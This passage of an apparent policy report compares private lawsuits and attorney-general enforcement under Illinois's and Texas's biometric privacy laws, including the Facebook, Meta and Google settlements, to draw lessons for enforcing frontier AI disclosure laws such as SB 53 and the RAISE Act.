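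One of these cases closely resembles a false claim about AI safety. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misled the government about how far it complied with security rules in its contracts. Few outsiders could have discovered the problem. The Justice Department declined to take over the case, and Markus continued alone. In 2022 the company settled during the trial for $9 million without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million.

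An employee of an AI developer could sue under the act today if the company lied about a safety test to win or keep a federal contract and the test mattered to the government's decision to pay. A lie told only to the public would not qualify. The government can also have a case dismissed over the whistleblower's objection, so the act does not remove political discretion.

Copying the rewards into SB 53 would require larger penalties or a separate fund to pay the rewards. Thirty percent of the $1 million maximum is $300,000, which is too little for someone who may lose a well-paid career and valuable shares. The legislature would also have to decide whether whistleblowers could continue alone, as Markus did, when the attorney general declined to take the case, or could only collect a reward if the state won.

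No legislature appears to have considered a bill that would let private parties sue on the state's behalf over frontier AI disclosures. The closest federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would let employees sue over retaliation, but would not pay them for exposing a violation or let them seek penalties for it.

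## Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas both require companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry. Illinois lets people whose rights a company violates sue for statutory damages of $1,000 or $5,000, while Texas lets only its attorney general sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Facebook's owner has had to pay over the same feature in both states, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

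### Two versions of one rule

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and people feared it would sell their prints. Under the act, a company must explain in writing what biometric data it collects and why, and get written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and follow it, much as SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

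In Illinois, "any person aggrieved by a violation" can sue, according to the text in the General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*. A plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if it was larger. They can also recover legal fees and get an injunction.

Texas does not require written consent or a published schedule. The current section of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* took effect in April 2009. The legislature's earlier *H.B. No. 678* (2001) contained the same consent requirement, maximum penalty and enforcer, and was due to take effect in September 2001.

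The Texas statute provides that the attorney general "may" sue and mentions no one else. The attorney general's office claims "exclusive authority" in its guidance page, *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. A 2023 bill would have let affected individuals seek the penalty too, but the current statute gives them no such right.

### From two suits a year to more than 300

Plaintiffs filed an average of only about two suits a year under the Illinois law from 2008 through 2016, according to Riley's *Privacy Class Actions Continue To Proliferate As Plaintiffs Search For Winning Theories*. The first prominent cases, including the one against Facebook, came in 2015, so a private right of action with guaranteed damages took about seven years to produce much enforcement. Lawyers needed a target worth suing, and they did not know whether a client without a financial loss could win.

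On January 25, 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that a violation of someone's rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act is enough to make them "aggrieved" and therefore able to sue. An amusement park had scanned a 14-year-old's thumb for a season pass without his mother's written consent. Neither had lost money, and nobody had stolen the print. The court reasoned that the legislature had relied on the threat of private suits to make companies comply, so people should not have to wait for an injury before suing.

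Maatman, Ahlering and Karasik (2019) counted 151 class actions filed in the next 148 days. The increase had begun earlier, with 57 suits in 2017, but the total reached 321 in 2019, according to figures in Legal Newsline (2025). It then stayed above 300 every year through 2024.

Most defendants were employers that used fingerprints to record working hours. Workers can easily detect a violation because they touch the scanner every day and know whether anyone asked for their consent. Customers cannot see a skipped safety test, so an AI disclosure law modeled on the Illinois law would probably produce far fewer cases.

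A federal court also limited private suits over the duty to publish a schedule for destroying data. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a worker who used her fingerprint to buy snacks from a vending machine sued its operator for failing to get her consent and for publishing no schedule. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled that she had standing to sue over consent but not over the schedule, because the company owed the duty to publish to the public in general. Illinois courts could still hear both claims. A plaintiff who sued only because a developer had not published its safety framework would face the same objection in federal court.

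### What Facebook paid in Illinois

In 2011 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which compared faces in uploaded photos with stored templates of users' faces and proposed names. Illinois users alleged that Facebook had created the templates without written consent. Facebook argued that they had suffered no real harm, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2019. In January 2020 the company agreed to settle for $550 million. The trial judge doubted that this was enough, and the parties raised it to $650 million, which he approved in 2021.

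Nearly 1.6 million of the roughly 6.9 million class members filed claims and received close to $400 each, while their lawyers received $97.5 million. Google+ users, who could not claim statutory damages of this kind, received at most $12 each.

Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off by default for class members and delete their templates unless they consented. In November 2021 its owner, by then called Meta, abandoned the feature and promised to delete more than a billion templates. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) reported that Meta gave public concern and unclear regulation as its reasons. The Illinois case had just cost Meta $650 million and probably influenced the decision, but the company was also facing criticism from regulators and privacy groups elsewhere.

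### A claim for every scan

The Illinois legislature had set damages "for each violation" without saying whether a worker who scanned a finger 1,000 times had suffered one violation or 1,000. In *Cothron v. White Castle*, the state's highest court ruled 4–3 in February 2023 that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had required staff to scan their fingers to see their pay records. The company estimated that a class of about 9,500 workers could seek more than $17 billion. The majority replied that judges could award less, and asked the legislature to reconsider the rule if it disliked the result.

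Lawsuits increased sharply after the ruling. Duane Morris (2024), a law firm that defends companies in these cases, counted about 61 suits from the start of 2023 until the ruling and 150 in an equal period afterwards. Yet the total for 2023 was only 15 percent higher than for 2022, so the ruling may have led lawyers to file many suits sooner that they would have filed anyway. The ruling also made going to trial much riskier for companies, although White Castle itself settled for about $9.4 million in 2024.

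In August 2024, Illinois amended the act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method owes that person at most one award. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied this limit to pending cases in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. One plaintiff had alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, worth up to $7.5 million at $5,000 each (Duane Morris, *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). Under the limit, he can win at most $5,000 for those scans.

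The ruling is a federal court's prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, according to Hutchinson's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. The state court could still disagree. Either way, people can still sue without proving harm, and Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026) warned employers not to treat *Clay* as a "broad safe harbor".

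Legal Newsline (2026) reported that new suits fell about 65 percent, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, and that class settlements fell from more than $206 million to $136.6 million. The defence lawyers who compiled the figures credit the amendment. Better compliance may also have contributed, since a consent form costs an employer almost nothing.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also do not clearly define a violation, but their maximum penalties limit the consequences. If either law added Illinois's damages, and a million subscribers each had a $1,000 claim over one false safety statement, the developer could owe $1 billion. A legislature could allow private suits without that risk by capping total damages for the whole class, as Congress has done in some consumer-credit laws.

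### Two decades without a public case in Texas

Texas sued Meta over Tag Suggestions in February 2022. It was the first lawsuit under the state's biometric law, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures $1.4 Billion Settlement with Meta*. The current section of the law was then almost 13 years old, and the legislature had approved the original rule more than 20 years earlier.

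Facebook's launch of Tag Suggestions in 2011 is a better starting point than 2001, when few companies collected biometric data on a large scale. Private plaintiffs in Illinois sued about four years after the launch. Texas sued almost eleven years after the launch, when Meta had already ended the feature.

Texas moved quickly once it had sued Meta, and the two sides reached a settlement in May 2024, weeks before trial. They announced it in July. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $500 million at once and $225 million in each of the next four years, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Meta must also tell the attorney general about current or planned activities that may fall under the biometric law. If Texas objects, the two sides have 60 days to try to resolve the dispute. A similar term in an AI settlement could let an attorney general question a developer's testing plans before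 the developer released a model.

Texas sued Google over biometric data in October 2022, when it already had another case against the company over location tracking and private browsing. Google settled both cases for $1.375 billion in 2025, so the figure does not show how much the biometric claims alone were worth. The amount is surprisingly high because Google had been winning. A Texas appeals court had ruled in January that the state could not sue Google there over location tracking, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025), though Texas had appealed.

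Google said it had changed the products long before and that the deal imposed no new restrictions. A coalition of 40 states settled similar location claims in 2022 for far less, $391.5 million, but obtained limits on how Google shared location data and a yearly compliance report. If the goal is safer conduct, the smaller settlement may have been better.

### Private lawyers working for the state

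Texas used private lawyers as well as its own to win these sums. Attorney General Ken Paxton hired private firms that would be paid only if the state won or settled, according to an investigation of the contracts by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Their fee was the lower of a percentage of the recovery and four times their normal hourly charges.

In the Meta case, Keller Postman could have claimed up to 11 percent of the settlement, or $154 million, but its hours and expenses came to $97 million. One day of work by its lead lawyer, Zina Bash, cost the state $24,570. The same hours would have cost $641 when she worked in Paxton's office. The state paid the two firms on the case $143 million, about a tenth of the settlement. Norton Rose Fulbright billed another $156.5 million for the Google cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win*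 (2026).

Paxton argued that his office could not match the resources of companies like these, and the hours his outside lawyers worked on the Meta case partly supported him. Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) reports that Keller Postman recorded about 28,000 hours and McKool Smith about half as many. Together, that is about 21 years of work for one lawyer at 2,000 hours a year. But Paxton's office employs more than 700 lawyers, and Chris Toth, a former director of the national association of attorneys general, told ProPublica that large states should be able to handle such cases themselves. Paxton also had personal or political ties to several of the lawyers he hired, and Texas law did not require him to seek competing bids.

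This arrangement blurs the line between public and private enforcement because the attorney general decides whether to sue, but lawyers with a financial stake in the outcome do much of the work. Darren McCarty, who once ran civil litigation for Paxton, told ProPublica that such lawyers have a reason to focus on money instead of the terms that best protect residents, and the Google settlement is consistent with that concern.

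California and New York are unlikely to follow Texas in hiring private firms on contingency to bring cases under their AI laws. ProPublica reported that their attorneys general had awarded no contingency contracts since 2015, and a share of an SB 53 penalty would attract few firms.

### The results side by side

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first prominent case | About 7 years | Almost 13 years from the current section; more than 20 from the 2001 bill |
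| Defendants | More than 2,000 suits since 2017, some against the same companies | 2 known: Meta and Google |
| Sums | More than $1 billion in settlements, including Facebook's $650 million | $1.4 billion from Meta; $1.375 billion from Google, partly for other claims |
| Who received the money | Class members who filed claims, and their lawyers | The state and its outside law firms |
| Small firms sued | Employers of all sizes, but no reliable count of small ones | None known |
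| Products withdrawn or changed | Facebook turned face recognition off by default for the class, and Meta later ended it | Meta must give notice of biometric projects; Google accepted no new restrictions |

The two states differ most for ordinary employers. Suppose a warehouse makes 50 workers clock in by fingerprint without asking for consent. In Illinois, the workers could now win up to $50,000 in total if the employer was negligent, or $250,000 if it was reckless, plus legal fees. In Texas, the maximum penalty is at least $1.25 million, but the state has brought no known case against such a company, so the expected penalty is close to zero. The Cybersecurity Law Report (2025) observed that even the Texas settlements with Meta and Google may seem irrelevant to most companies.

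That weakness matters less for SB 53, which covers only a handful of large developers. But California lacks the financial reason Texas had to choose large companies. A penalty of $25,000 for each of several million users gives Texas enormous bargaining power, whereas SB 53's maximum penalty does not rise with the number of people who use a model.

Large companies sometimes responded to the Texas law even without being sued. In 2018 Google did not offer users in Illinois or Texas a popular feature that matched selfies with paintings, although Texas had never sued anyone under its law. Meta switched off some face filters in the two states in May 2022, three months after Texas sued it, while denying that the filters used face recognition. A high penalty that nobody has yet enforced can evidently deter a cautious company with good lawyers, at least when withdrawing the product costs little.

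### Payment per affected resident

Neither settlement states how many Texans' faces Facebook scanned, so a comparison depends on assumptions. The Illinois class of 6.9 million equalled about 54 percent of the state's 12.8 million residents at the 2020 census. If Facebook scanned the same proportion of the 29.1 million Texans counted in that census, it affected about 15.7 million of them.

| Facebook's case | Illinois | Texas |
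|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Affected residents | 6.9 million | 15.7 million, assumed |
| Payment per affected resident | $94 | $89 |
| Lawyers' share | 15% | About 10% |
| Paid directly to residents | Nearly $400 per claimant | Nothing |
| Total at one violation per person | $6.9 billion at $1,000 | About $392 billion at $25,000 |

Private and public enforcement cost Meta almost the same per person, even though the Texas penalty was 25 times Illinois's lower award. The Texas figure is worth somewhat less after accounting for four years of inflation and Meta paying in instalments. The estimate also assumes that Texans used Facebook about as much as people in Illinois did. If only 40 percent of Texans were affected, the payment would be about $120 per affected person.

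Who receives the money does not affect deterrence, but it matters to the people whose faces Facebook scanned. The Texas attorney general's office told Texas Scorecard that most of Meta's payment goes into the state's general revenue fund, where the legislature decides how to spend it (*Will Texans See Relief After $1.4 Billion Settlement With Meta*). Three-quarters of the Illinois class also received nothing, because they did not file a claim.

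### How much Texas owed to the Illinois suits

The Illinois case may help explain why Meta paid Texas a similar amount per resident. Scaled up to the population of Texas, the Illinois settlement comes to $1.48 billion, close to what Meta paid. When Texas sued, private lawyers had spent seven years on the Illinois case. They had worked out how the face templates fitted the legal definition, defeated Facebook's main objections and shown that the company would pay hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid a trial. Google had also agreed to pay $100 million in an Illinois case over Google Photos before Texas brought its biometric suit against the company.

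Texas may also have benefited from evidence that the private plaintiffs had obtained through discovery. Court filings and rulings were public. Judges often restrict the use of confidential records in other cases, though, and there is no evidence that Texas received any. Either way, Texas's success is poor evidence of what an attorney general would have achieved without earlier private suits to follow. California's case against OpenAI did not follow a private suit, but it involved a hack that the victim had already exposed.

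The settlements also do not establish that the legal theories behind them were right, because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones when a loss could cost billions. In June 2024, after Meta had agreed on settlement terms with Texas, a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the Illinois law did not cover the face signatures Facebook created for people who did not use it, because those signatures could not identify anyone. Meta might have tried a similar argument at trial in Texas.

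Legislators in both states later narrowed their laws. Illinois limited damages, and since January 2026 Texas has exempted using biometric data to develop or train AI, unless the system is meant to identify a particular person. Texas faced a reaction from business despite relying on public enforcement, though the exemption was part of a broader AI law and may have had little to do with the two settlements.

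### Washington's quieter law

Washington provides a rough comparison for the delay in Texas. Its 2017 biometric law "may be enforced solely by the attorney general", according to the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.375 RCW* (2023), and the attorney general appears to have brought no public case under it in nine years. But there may have been few violations to pursue, because the law has unusually broad exceptions. It does not cover data generated from photographs, which rules out a case like the one over Tag Suggestions, and it does not require consent for security uses.

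In 2023 Washington passed a health-privacy law that also covers biometric data and lets consumers sue if they have lost money or property. A customer sued Amazon under it in February 2025, less than a year after its main duties took effect, though that case was about location data. The quick suit suggests that private lawyers follow new statutes more closely now than they did when Illinois passed its biometric privacy law in 2008.

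Attorneys general can also act faster than the record under the biometric laws suggests. The Texas office left the biometric law unused for more than a decade but brought its first case under the general privacy law in only six months, because it already had a specialist team. New York's AI unit is therefore a more encouraging sign for the RAISE Act than anything in the act's penalty clause.
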